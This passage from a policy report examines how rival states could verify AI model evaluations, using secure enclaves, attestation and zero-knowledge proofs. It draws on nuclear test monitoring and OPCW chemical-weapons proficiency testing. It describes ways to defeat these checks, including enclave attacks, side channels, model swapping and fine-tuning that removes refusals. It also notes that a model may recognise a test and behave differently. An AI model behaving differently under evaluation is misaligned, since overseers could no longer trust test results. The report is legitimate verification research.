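AVERI could not check all of the software either. Gemini's code relies on Google's own functions as well as public ones, and replacing Google's functions was too big an engineering job for the pilot. Some of the code was therefore neither open to inspection nor restricted to the list of permitted functions, which Google disclosed and AVERI accepted. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact compiled file from it because Google's private signing keys go into each build.

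Isaac and colleagues write that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, but the technology did not guarantee this. Even without a network connection, uninspected code can pass information to someone watching the machine, for example by taking slightly longer to answer certain questions, and Google was in a position to watch. Google very probably didn't see the prompts, since it had little to gain from a few prompts for an old model and would have risked its reputation.

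Most of these weaknesses have obvious remedies, some of which Trask and colleagues plan to work on. The test could run in another company's cloud, AVERI could verify the attestation itself, and Google could rewrite the code with public functions, all of which a treaty would need.

### Physical attacks

In commercial use, the company that runs the cloud software usually owns the machines too. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a design that protects against this company as the software operator but assumes it will not tamper with the hardware. Between rival states, that assumption would be unwarranted whenever the machine was on one state's territory.

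In 2025, researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a device attached to a machine's memory to extract secrets from enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the way current chips encrypt memory, and explains that a real fix would require changes to the processor. A stolen signing key would do the most damage, because its holder could sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer, and the evaluator would then send its questions to an unprotected machine.

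The makers' position is roughly that they never meant enclaves to stop physical attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, AMD's design doesn't promise to resist them, though its firmware now checks for one related type of attack at start-up and reports the check in the attestation. Scher and Thiergart had already noted in 2024 that Nvidia didn't design its GPU protection to withstand advanced physical attacks. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), a workshop paper, argued that the makers should include physical attacks in their threat models.

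*TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks require access to the machine, so a well-guarded data centre is much safer. Two rivals would need a data centre that both trusted. However, guards don't stop every attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed that software alone could extract the secret behind the signing keys from an older generation of AMD processors.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices for AI chips. These devices would run double-blind evaluations and reveal only the final result. Scher and Thiergart describe a version with an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one such device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

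### Whose chips?

AMD, Intel and Nvidia are all American companies. China would have to assume that the US government could order one of them to hand over a key or certify a false one, and forbid the company to disclose this. An American institute would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

The two states could run each test twice, once on each side's chips. If the scores matched, neither state could have faked the result alone. But the weights and the questions would then be on two machines, and a weakness in either machine could expose them.

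The model is the more valuable of the two secrets. A state whose questions leak can write new ones, but it can't recall a leaked model that cost billions of dollars to train. A Chinese developer would therefore probably insist that the test run on Chinese chips in a Chinese building. An American evaluator could accept that only if it assumed that its questions would leak and used each of them once. The enclave would then be little improvement over sending questions to a server the evaluator doesn't control.

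For now, enclaves look most useful where the parties distrust each other only moderately, such as a company and an institute in a friendly country. They would also make cheating harder for a rival state. One dishonest administrator can steal questions from an ordinary server, but stealing them from an enclave requires specialists and equipment, and the thief risks discovery. This protection may be enough for an ordinary refusal test, but not for questions that contain details of a biological weapon.

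### What the evaluator takes home

AVERI's staff read and marked Gemini's replies. Between rivals, letting the tester read the replies would create a new problem, because a developer that can't see the questions can't tell whether they are really test questions. An intelligence agency could ask an unreleased model to find flaws in a particular country's software and keep the answers.

To prevent this, the enclave could release only a score, but then another model would have to do the marking inside it. Judge models did much better with Singapore and South Korea's narrow criteria than they did in Vancouver, so marking by a model may be manageable for simple tests.

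A state whose model failed would also want to see why. The enclave could encrypt the full record of the test with two keys, one for each side, so that the two sides could open it only together. Opening it would reveal the questions, which could then not be reused, but this would happen only after a dispute.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even a perfect enclave shows only that the model loaded into it passed. In the 2026 pilot, Google loaded the weights, and Trask and colleagues describe no check that its customers use the same ones. In 2025, Beers and Toner wrote that OpenMined's future set-ups could detect if an audited model were swapped for an unaudited one.

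Scher and Thiergart's proposal to compare hashes could solve this if the developer also ran the released model in enclaves, so that the chips in customers' servers signed a hash as the chip in the test did. The inspector would not need to see any weights. But every server would have to take part, and the inspector would need to be sure that none were undeclared.

Someone would also have to check the software that produces the hashes. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a Google system that serves a model with attestation. Fifteen of those days went to the public summary, and NCC Group reviewed only selected parts of the system in detail.

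After fine-tuning, the hashes no longer match. Changing even one weight out of a hundred billion produces a completely different hash, and so does compressing the model. The inspector can tell that the model has changed but not whether the change matters. Scher and Thiergart say that developers often modify a model between the version that outside testers see and the one they release. They suggest a secure audit trail, a record of changes that could prove that one model came from another with only a few alterations. But a small alteration can have a large effect. A short round of fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals, so an agreement would have to require a new test after some small changes.

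A developer can also fine-tune a model without changing the original weights, by adding a small file called an adapter. If the inspector compares only the main weight file, the hashes will match even though the model behaves differently. The hash therefore has to cover everything the server loads.

Added tools are harder to deal with. The same weights may answer single questions in the test and later work for hours as an agent with a web browser and a code editor. The hash could include the developer's own tools and standing instructions, but then each edit to the instructions would require a new certificate, and tools that customers attach on their own computers would still be left out. Evaluators' best option is probably to test the model with the strongest tools they can think of and set an expiry date on the certificate.

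A cheaper check, suggested by Scher and Thiergart, is to repeat the test through the ordinary service after release and compare the results. This requires no enclaves in the released product. Suppose the model refused about 95% of 400 requests in the enclave and the released version refuses 90% of similar requests. With 400 new requests, the drop would be statistically significant about three times in four. The check would not catch a state that kept a stronger model for its own use.

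### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs let an evaluator check a calculation without trusting any chip maker. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works like a hash and fixes the model without revealing it. The evaluator then sends the questions, and the developer returns the answers with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced them. The evaluator can check the proof on its own computer and learns nothing about the weights beyond what the answers reveal. Chinese and American institutes could both accept such a proof, even if the model ran on a chip that one of them distrusted.

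This protects only one side's secret, because the developer has to see the questions to compute the answers. The questions need to stay secret only until the developer has committed to a model, but once the developer has seen them, the evaluator can't use them again. The commitment can also be used to check whether a later model is the same one, although fine-tuning and tools cause the same difficulties.

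The other drawback of proofs is that they take far more computing than the answer itself, whereas an enclave slows a model down by only a few per cent. By 2024, researchers could prove a single pass through a medium-sized language model in several minutes, when the pass itself took about a second. At that rate, proving the work of an agent that runs for hours would be impractical, though proving a short test might be feasible.

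The evaluator could also ask for only some of the proofs. The developer would commit to all 400 answers first, and the evaluator would then choose 30 at random for the developer to prove. If the developer had faked 40 of the answers, the 30 would include at least one fake about 96% of the time. Rival states might well accept the computing needed for 30 proofs, even if each proof took a thousand times as much as its answer.

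## Nuclear measurements by rival states

Even with secure enclaves, a rival state has to rely on a machine that somebody else built or guards. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had the same problem with nuclear weapons and twice worked on it together. In 1988 each let the other measure one of its underground explosions, which helped bring a treaty into force. From 1996 to 2002 the United States and Russia worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, on ways to check a container of weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. That project produced working instruments, but inspectors never used them.

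### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It limited each test to 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country was to monitor the other with its own equipment, which for the United States mostly meant seismometers outside the Soviet Union. Neither country ratified the treaty for 16 years, though both promised to respect the limit.

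According to Lamb's *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (1988), the State Department put the uncertainty of these seismic estimates at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A 300-kiloton explosion would appear to be within the 150-kiloton limit about one time in 40. A state that complied with the limit could also appear to violate it. If it tested at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates would be over the limit, however precise the method.

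Geology made Soviet tests look larger than they were. American seismologists had learned to convert ground motion into explosive yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep below the site absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old, cold and solid, and carries seismic waves much better, so using the Nevada conversion there would overestimate a test's yield. By 1987 the Reagan administration had formally accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

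From 1983 the United States wanted to measure explosions at the test site itself, while the Soviet Union preferred to use seismometers. The two governments also wanted different treaties. The Soviet Union reportedly wanted to negotiate a ban on all tests, but on-site measurement doesn't help with such a ban because inspectors need to know in advance where and when a test will take place. Lamb thought that insisting on this method could even hinder stricter limits.

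### Cables and seismometers

The American method, CORRTEX, measures the shock wave close to the bomb. Engineers lower the bomb down a deep shaft and run an electrical cable down a second hole roughly 10 metres away. Equipment at the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return. When the bomb explodes, the spreading shock wave crushes more and more of the cable, so the pulses come back sooner. The timings show the shock wave's speed, which is higher for a bigger explosion.

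Lamb gives a simplified formula for the speed D of the shock wave at a distance R from the bomb:

D = A × [1 + (R_t/R)^1.5].

A depends on the rock and is 2.8 kilometres per second for the granite in his example. R_t is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield, from 20 metres for 150 kilotons to about 25 metres for 300. Ten metres from the explosion, the shock wave therefore travels at about 10.7 kilometres per second if the yield is 150 kilotons and about 14 if it is 300. To estimate the yield to within 30%, an inspector has to know the speed to within about 10%.

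The method also exposes secrets. A bomb's container can be 15 metres long and can distort the shock wave, so inspectors have to check its outside dimensions. The cable also picks up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which a specialist could analyse to learn about the bomb's design. American engineers had designed the CORRTEX recorders not to record the pulse.

The seismic method works at a distance of hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Analysts measure the size of the waves and estimate the yield from a curve based on earlier explosions. On a typical curve, the magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so a reading that is 0.3 too high makes the yield look about 2.5 times too large. A few explosions of known yield at the same site can remove most of this kind of error.

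American officials called CORRTEX a direct measurement of yield and seismology an indirect one. Lamb rejects the distinction because both methods record a signal that has passed through rock, and both give the wrong yield if the analyst misjudges the rock's properties.

### Two explosions in 1988

According to Lamb, the Soviet Union suggested experiments at the two test sites in April 1987, but an American statement from September 1988 (Reagan Library, 1988) attributes the experiment to a US initiative. The governments agreed on the details in May 1988, in a text and annex that ran to 105 pages. Twenty specialists from each country had already visited the other's test site. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that American and Soviet technicians had worked together in Nevada since April.

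The visitors could install cables in the hole with the bomb and in a second hole beside it. Soviet engineers said they could not drill the second hole accurately enough, so the Americans flew in their own rig and crew. Each country also recorded both explosions at five of its own seismic stations. To help with calibration, each gave the other the yields and seismic records of five of its earlier tests.

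The Soviet Union first proposed that each country explode its own bomb at the other's site. The visitors would then have known roughly what yield to expect and could have checked every method against it. Instead, each country supplied the bomb for its own site, so the visitors had no independent figure for the yield. The two sides agreed to treat the cable measurement from the hole that held the bomb as the true yield for the experiment.

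The Nevada explosion took place on 17 August. According to press reports cited by Lamb, experts expected a yield of about 140 kilotons, and the American seismic estimate agreed. But one of the two American cable measurements came out slightly above 150 and the other slightly above 160. If the true yield was 140 and the method was as accurate as the State Department said, there was only about one chance in 300 of two readings that high. The Energy Department decided to settle the yield by analysing the radioactive debris. That method can reveal a bomb's design, so the department could hardly have asked to use it on a Soviet bomb.

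The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the cable measurements. Their uncertainty was a factor of 1.28 at the 68% level, so an error of 20% would not have been surprising and the close match was partly luck.

Without waiting for such comparisons, the American government announced on the day of the second explosion that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive, and that the Soviet Union should accept its routine use.

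### The 1990 protocol

In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty. The protocol accepted both methods and came into force that December. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other country could measure the shock wave on site and record seismic waves at three named stations inside the testing country. Above 35 kilotons it could inspect the test site and take rock samples.

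These triggers were well below the limit of 150 kilotons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) explains that this made cheating harder. Without inspections, the Soviet Union could cheat by making a larger explosion look like one of 150 kilotons. With them, it had to make the explosion look like one of about 35 kilotons to keep American inspectors from coming to the site. The committee thought the Soviet Union might manage this with a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge underground cavity, but the cavity would take years to dig and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

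Under the protocol, the inspecting country first hands over its instruments with circuit diagrams and operating instructions, and the host may examine every component. For a test, the inspectors can bring two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chooses one set for the measurement, adds its own seals and may take up to 30 days to examine the other without the inspectors present.

The two countries treated the cables differently. They mixed the cables from both sets at random, divided them into two new sets, and then let the host choose which set to use and which to examine. Suppose each set has six cables and the inspectors have hidden a recording device in every cable of one set. Without mixing, there is a one-in-two chance that the host uses the altered set and examines the other. With mixing, the chance that all six altered cables end up in the set for use is one in 924. Mixing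 doesn't help if the inspectors alter only one cable, since there is still an even chance that the host won't examine it.

For each cable, the host also supplied a device that cut off any signal unrelated to the yield. Both countries had to approve the design, and neither could touch the device unless the other was watching. After the explosion, the inspectors made two identical copies of the data, let the host choose one and kept the other. If the inspectors wanted photographs, the host's staff took them.

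The Senate committee still expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the inspections, and complained that the government had not fully assessed the risks in Nevada. But it said that estimates of the yields of past Soviet tests had fallen because of better analysis, better knowledge of Soviet geology and calibration with on-site measurements. It could now rule out any major violation, but could not rule out a few slight ones.

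American inspectors never used their new rights at a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear explosion in October 1990, a few weeks before the protocol came into force.

### Plutonium behind an information barrier

Viktor Mikhailov led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada. In *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the Lab-to-Lab archive on cooperation between the weapons laboratories, he calls the chance to meet American physicists the experiment's main result. In September 1996, as Russia's minister of atomic energy, he launched the Trilateral Initiative with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix. Both countries had large amounts of plutonium from dismantled warheads, and they wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that some of it had permanently left their weapons programmes.

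Much of the plutonium was still in the shape of weapon parts. An ordinary IAEA measurement would have revealed its exact mass and its mix of isotopes, and Russia treated the mix as secret. The inspectors would also have come from many countries, including some without nuclear weapons, and both governments had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to help such countries acquire them.

The three parties therefore decided to check only a few attributes. A sealed container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 could not exceed 0.1, as is typical of weapons material, and the total mass had to be above an agreed minimum.

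The instrument calculates the mass of plutonium from two measurements. A gamma-ray detector measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and often gives off several neutrons at once, so detectors around the container can estimate its quantity by counting neutrons that arrive together. If the ratio is 0.06 and there are 240 grams of plutonium-240, the container holds 240/0.06 = 4,000 grams of plutonium-239, or 4.24 kilograms of the two together. If the agreed minimum is 2 kilograms, a green light comes on.

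The detectors and the computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, called the information barrier, which lets out no signal except the light the inspector sees. The barrier erases its data whenever it loses power, and opening the door cuts the power.

In August 2000 American laboratories showed Russian visitors a system of this kind at Los Alamos and ran it on a part from a real weapon. It checked six attributes, including the age of the plutonium and the symmetry of the object. Engineers at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, built another version with American support. They demonstrated it to American visitors in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended.

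By 2002 the three parties had drafted most of a model agreement for the inspections. That September they declared the work complete, but neither government then put any plutonium under inspection. They hadn't settled how much material to submit or who would pay, and new governments in Washington and Moscow had less interest in the project. The IAEA never had to rely on any of the instruments, so it is hard to say whether they would have been good enough.

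### Who handled the instrument last?

An information barrier has to satisfy a host and an inspector who distrust each other. The host needs to be sure that the barrier doesn't store or transmit secrets, and engineers call this check certification. The inspector needs to be sure that a green light means the object really contains plutonium, which is checked through authentication. Each wants to be the last to examine the instrument before the measurement, because the last person alone with it could have altered it. After the measurement, the host will not let the inspector take the instrument away, since it may have recorded something secret.

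The American and Russian laboratories tried to reduce this problem by designing the equipment together. If both sides have agreed on every part and line of software, each knows what the equipment should contain. But the equipment that is actually built may still differ from the design.

Choosing at random from identical units helps with this. Suppose the host builds ten and alters one to show a green light for any container. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. The host escapes detection only if the inspector picks the altered unit for the measurement, a one-in-ten chance. If the host alters more than one, at least one altered unit will be among the nine. This assumes the inspector can recognise an alteration, which is doubtful for a modern computer chip.

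Both sides can then seal the chosen unit and lock it in a store that neither can enter alone. Seals show tampering only if the inspector can tell a genuine seal from a good copy, and they do not protect against changes made before the unit was sealed.

Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton later built an information barrier around the 6502, the 1970s processor used in the Apple II. Its designers had no reason to hide anything that would affect an arms inspection decades later. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, so a specialist can examine it under a microscope. An Nvidia H100, the graphics processor used in the first double-blind tests of AI models, has 80 billion.

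The inspector can also test the instrument on plutonium of known mass before and after measuring the secret object. But a host could build in a hidden switch that makes the instrument work correctly on the known sample and show a green light for everything else.

Bucknall and colleagues mention another solution, from the Open Skies Treaty. Under the treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with agreed sensors, and the observed country could inspect the other's aircraft before the flight or insist on supplying its own. This was easier for aerial photography than it would be for measuring plutonium, since the observers could tell from the photographs whether the camera had worked.

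### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without a trusted computer. They adapted zero-knowledge proofs from calculations to physical objects. The inspector compares the warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a panel of detectors. Detectors behind thicker parts register fewer neutrons, so an ordinary panel would record an image of the design. To prevent this, the host loads the panel beforehand with a negative of the expected image. Suppose one detector will receive 200 neutrons and another 900. The host starts the first at about 800 and the second at about 100, and after the measurement both show about 1,000. A genuine warhead produces the same reading across the whole panel.

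The random variation doesn't reveal the design either. If the host varies the starting counts in the right way, every detector's final count has an average of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32, whatever part of the warhead was in front of it. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so there are no electronics to tamper with.

A host with a fake warhead might load the panel with the negative of the fake. The host therefore has to prepare two panels, and the inspector picks at random which one to use with the fake and which with the reference warhead. If the panel made for the fake is used with the reference, an image appears and reveals the fraud. If the host loads both panels for the real design, the fake produces an image. The host avoids detection only if it guesses the inspector's choice, which it will do half the time. Its chance of avoiding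 detection over five rounds with fresh panels is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

However, if a technician accidentally puts a genuine warhead slightly out of position, its image no longer cancels the negative, and the difference reveals part of the design. The inspector also needs some reason to believe that the reference warhead is real. The inspector could pick it at random from a deployed missile, on the assumption that no country would arm its missiles with fakes. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the imaging method on blocks of steel and aluminium, but no country has adopted it for real warheads.

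### What carries over to AI testing

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system to check how an AI data centre uses its chips. The firm names the 1988 experiment as an inspiration in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Shih and colleagues also draw on past cooperation and discuss how the United States and China could develop verification tools that both would trust.

The procedures for handling equipment are probably the easiest part to copy. An AI evaluator could bring two identical servers and let the host choose one for the test and take the other apart, though this would not reveal a flaw hidden in 80 billion transistors. The host could supply a filter that lets out only the agreed result, much like the device on the CORRTEX cables. An agreement could also set the trigger for inspection well below the limit. If the limit were 20 flaws found in 100 programs, for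 example, inspectors might examine any model whose developer reports more than 5.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on monitoring AI training, Daley (2026) also recommends joint testing before governments commit to treaty positions. He warns of a vicious circle in which a state afraid of spying restricts access, the remaining uncertainty leads the other state to demand more, and that demand increases the fear. In 1988, by contrast, greater access helped to lower American estimates of the size of Soviet tests. One good calibration remained useful for years because test-site geology hardly changes, whereas AI models change every few months. Daley expects AI to become better at extracting secrets from data a state has already handed over.

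Daley also argues that governments, not scientists, decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and neither number came from a technical calculation. Lamb similarly complains that the Reagan administration never explained in the 1980s why it needed measurements accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Even at that accuracy, a 164-kiloton explosion would look legal one time in four. Two states negotiating over an AI test would have to decide just as arbitrarily whether 95 refusals out of 100 are enough.

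The yield of an explosion and the mass of a block of plutonium do not depend on which state measures them. When the cable readings in Nevada disagreed with the seismic estimate, the Americans could go back to the debris for a better answer. But when Singapore and South Korea got 58% and 35% for the same model on the same tasks, no third measurement could show which was right. Two states would have to agree on the test settings before a model's "true score" meant anything.

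The two sides could still calibrate part of the test. Each could train a small model with a hidden skill and see whether the other's evaluators found it. This would show whether the evaluators' methods work on small models with deliberately hidden skills, but it would be weaker evidence about a large model whose abilities nobody fully knows.

Another difference is that in the nuclear measurements, only the host had secrets to protect. The Soviet Union could read the manual for CORRTEX without affecting the shock wave that the instrument measured, whereas AI evaluators also have to keep their test questions secret from the host.

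Plutonium emits the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring them. Anyone who wants to fool an inspector who checks an instrument against a known sample has to build a hidden switch into the instrument. An AI model, however, may learn by itself to recognise a test and behave differently, even if its developer is honest and both states have examined every part of the equipment.

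## An international body that holds the secret samples

For chemical weapons, an international body holds the secret test material, and rival states accept its tests. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. The OPCW sends samples from its investigations to national laboratories, many of which belong to armed forces. A laboratory qualifies for this work by finding chemicals that the OPCW has hidden in test samples. China, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all enter laboratories in these tests.

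### Seven hidden chemicals

The OPCW usually runs two environmental tests a year. One national laboratory helps prepare the samples and another helps evaluate the answers. In the 57th test, in 2025, these were a Finnish institute and a US Army laboratory, according to OPCW (2025). In the 58th, which ended in March 2026 and whose results are in OPCW (2026), they were a South Korean and a Spanish laboratory. For a separate test on biomedical samples in 2026, OPCW (2025) named a British defence laboratory to help with the samples and a Chinese military laboratory to help with the evaluation.

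An assisting laboratory knows the answers or grades the results, so it can't take the test itself. It gets the top grade instead if it does its job properly. No other laboratory from the assisting countries took part in the 57th or 58th test, so the assisting laboratories weren't tempted to help one from their own country.

The preparers add a few chemicals to ordinary materials. In one test, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California received six samples, three of them hand sanitizer, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. The preparers often add a chemical that a weapon leaves behind, such as thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water. OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) allows concentrations as low as 1–10 parts per million. Laboratories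 have 15 days to report, and must identify each chemical with at least two techniques and submit the data.

Both tests in 2025–26 had seven hidden chemicals. A laboratory that identifies all of them gets an A, and one that misses one gets a B. It gets a C if it finds more than it misses and a D if it finds fewer than half. Reporting a chemical that could not have been in the sample means an F, whatever else the laboratory found. In the 57th test, an Algerian laboratory got six chemicals right but received an F for this reason. In the 58th, a Hungarian laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them. The rule on false positives is harsh, but a false positive in a real case could lead to a state being wrongly accused of using chemical weapons.

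To be designated to analyse real samples, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests. Atas, who heads a designated laboratory in Türkiye, points out that a laboratory can therefore miss only one chemical across the three tests. With seven chemicals in each test, that means one out of 21. A laboratory that finds 95% of chemicals in the long run would miss no more than one about 72% of the time, and a laboratory that finds 90% would do so only about 36% of the time.

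Designated laboratories normally have to take a test every year. Under OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (1998), a laboratory could lose its designation for a C, a D, a fail or a second B in three tests. Today the OPCW can suspend a laboratory instead. In either case, the OPCW stops sending the laboratory real samples until it meets the standard again. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, including four suspended laboratories. Judging by the grades, the four are in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

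The results also show how hard it is to keep secret tests equally difficult. Only 2 of the 17 regular participants got an A in the 57th test, compared with 12 of 25 in the 58th. Eleven laboratories took both. Nine of them did one grade better the second time, and the other two got the same grade. The nine may have learned from their mistakes, which laboratories have to explain in writing before they can enter again, but the 58th test was probably easier. At least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time in the 57th failed to identify one obscure chemical. A laboratory can therefore lose its status partly because of which test it happened to enter.

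### From the inspection site to the laboratory

When inspectors take a real sample, they divide it into eight parts, according to OPCW training material. The inspected state gets one part and can run its own analysis, which could contradict the inspectors' results if they later tampered with their parts. The inspectors use two parts on site and keep five for outside laboratories. At least two of these laboratories must analyse the sample, to protect against one being incompetent or dishonest.

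OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a trial of the rest of the procedure. A laboratory in Singapore supplied an organic liquid. The team leader split it, sealed the vials and packed them for transport to the Netherlands. Fibre-optic seals on the container would show whether anyone had opened it on the way. When the container arrived, OPCW staff checked the seals and weighed the vials.

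The OPCW's laboratory then packed three containers, for laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States. Each container held three vials that looked the same, one with the real sample, one with a control containing a known chemical, and one with a blank containing no relevant chemical. According to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, laboratories receive such vials without being told which is which.

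The control shows whether a laboratory misses chemicals that are present, and the blank shows whether it has dirty equipment or reports what it expects to find. Leaving the vials unmarked also makes cheating harder. A laboratory that wanted to protect its government by reporting a sample as clean would find chemicals in two vials and have to guess which was the control, unless it already knew from the news what to look for.

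All three laboratories identified the chemical in the control, reported nothing in the blank and found the same banned or restricted chemical in the real sample. One laboratory found a second such chemical after concentrating the sample heavily. Competent, honest laboratories can therefore disagree unless someone has set in advance the smallest trace that counts.

Someone also has to record who held the sample at each stage, so that a state that claims tampering has to say where it could have happened. The UN Secretary-General has a separate procedure for investigating alleged attacks, and UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis* advises investigators to keep such a record until the samples are destroyed.

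The exercise took about four weeks, from splitting the sample to the last report. Bad weather held up one container in an English port, and another waited three days for airport clearance. The OPCW concluded that its own laboratory would need guards around the clock whenever it stored real samples.

OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* says that the organisation does not publish which laboratories work on which case. But anyone who compares its published tables can make a good guess at which laboratories have handled real samples, though not from which investigation. Under OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that has analysed real samples well and identified the controls correctly has, since 2016, been able to receive an A without taking the next test. In the 2026 list, seven of the A's for the two latest tests carry a special mark, and none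 of those seven laboratories took the test in question or helped to run it. A custodian of AI tests would have to check its public reports for similar clues.

### Russia's objections

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed Russia. It then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical from samples its own experts collected (OPCW, *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting*, 2018).

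Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain. The OPCW's Executive Council rejected the proposal in April, with 6 members in favour, 15 against and 17 abstaining. Britain objected that a suspect should not help run the investigation. A state whose model was under suspicion would face the same objection if it asked to take part in the test.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) records that four designated laboratories analysed the samples. The OPCW's report of 12 April confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. It did not address who had used the chemical, a question that chemical analysis alone could not have settled.

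Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had confidential information from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), he said the analysis had found BZ, an incapacitating agent that he linked to NATO countries, and one of its precursors. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, replied that the precursor came from the control sample. This is very plausible, because the precursor, 3-quinuclidinol, was one of the seven chemicals in the 57th proficiency test.

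Russia had asked the OPCW to name the laboratories, and the OPCW had refused. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes a Spiez spokesman as saying that his laboratory's contract did not allow it to confirm or deny anything. A precaution meant to make the result more credible had given Russia a way to attack it, and the people best placed to correct the claim could not speak. The OPCW could have guarded against this by publishing a hash of a description of the control sample before sending the sample out. It could then have released the description when the dispute arose, and anyone could have checked that it had not been written afterwards. A custodian of AI tests could do the same with very little effort.

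In October 2018 the Dutch government announced that it had expelled four Russian military intelligence officers on 13 April, the day before Lavrov spoke. They had parked a car full of equipment beside the OPCW's headquarters to break into its wireless network, and they had train tickets to Switzerland, where the Dutch believed the Spiez laboratory was their next target. A body that held questions about cyberweapons would have to expect at least as much spying, and so would every laboratory that received the questions.

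Russia also rejected the OPCW's findings on Syria, its ally. In 2019 OPCW investigators concluded that an attack on the town of Douma had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. In a leaked paper, an OPCW engineer disputed the official account of how the gas cylinders had got there. The OPCW stood by its conclusion and replied that he and another critic had not seen all the evidence, but Russia cited their dissent at the United Nations. Experts in any serious testing body will sometimes disagree, and the body may be safer publishing the disagreement with a reply than letting a government reveal it.

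Russia never accepted the findings against itself or Syria, even though its own laboratories had passed the tests and could follow the method. Other states took the findings more seriously, and in June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24, against Russia's opposition, to let the OPCW say who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In November 2019 all members, including Russia, agreed to add Novichok agents to the Convention's list of controlled chemicals, though Russia still denied having broken the existing rules.

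If the United States and China were the only parties to an agreement, no majority could outvote a state that rejected a test result. The other state could respond to a failed test only on its own, for example by imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

### UNSCOM and American spying

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had a small core staff and relied on experts whom governments lent it and usually paid. Governments also supplied much of its equipment and intelligence, including flights by an American U-2 spy plane. The people who knew most about hidden weapons worked for defence ministries and intelligence agencies, so UNSCOM probably could not have done its work without them.

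Iraq accused the Americans on the teams of spying and expelled them for a time in 1997. In the autumn of 1998 the Washington Post reported that UNSCOM had been listening to Iraqi communications with American and Israeli help. The listening had a legitimate purpose, because the Iraqis were using radio to coordinate hiding weapons and documents from inspectors. But UNSCOM could not decode the recordings itself. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned that August, complained that the United States had taken over the operation and no longer shared enough of what it heard.

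American officials told the New York Times in January 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM teams. In March the Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's monitoring system, which radioed pictures from cameras at Iraqi factories to Baghdad. The equipment picked up Iraqi military communications, apparently without UNSCOM's knowledge.

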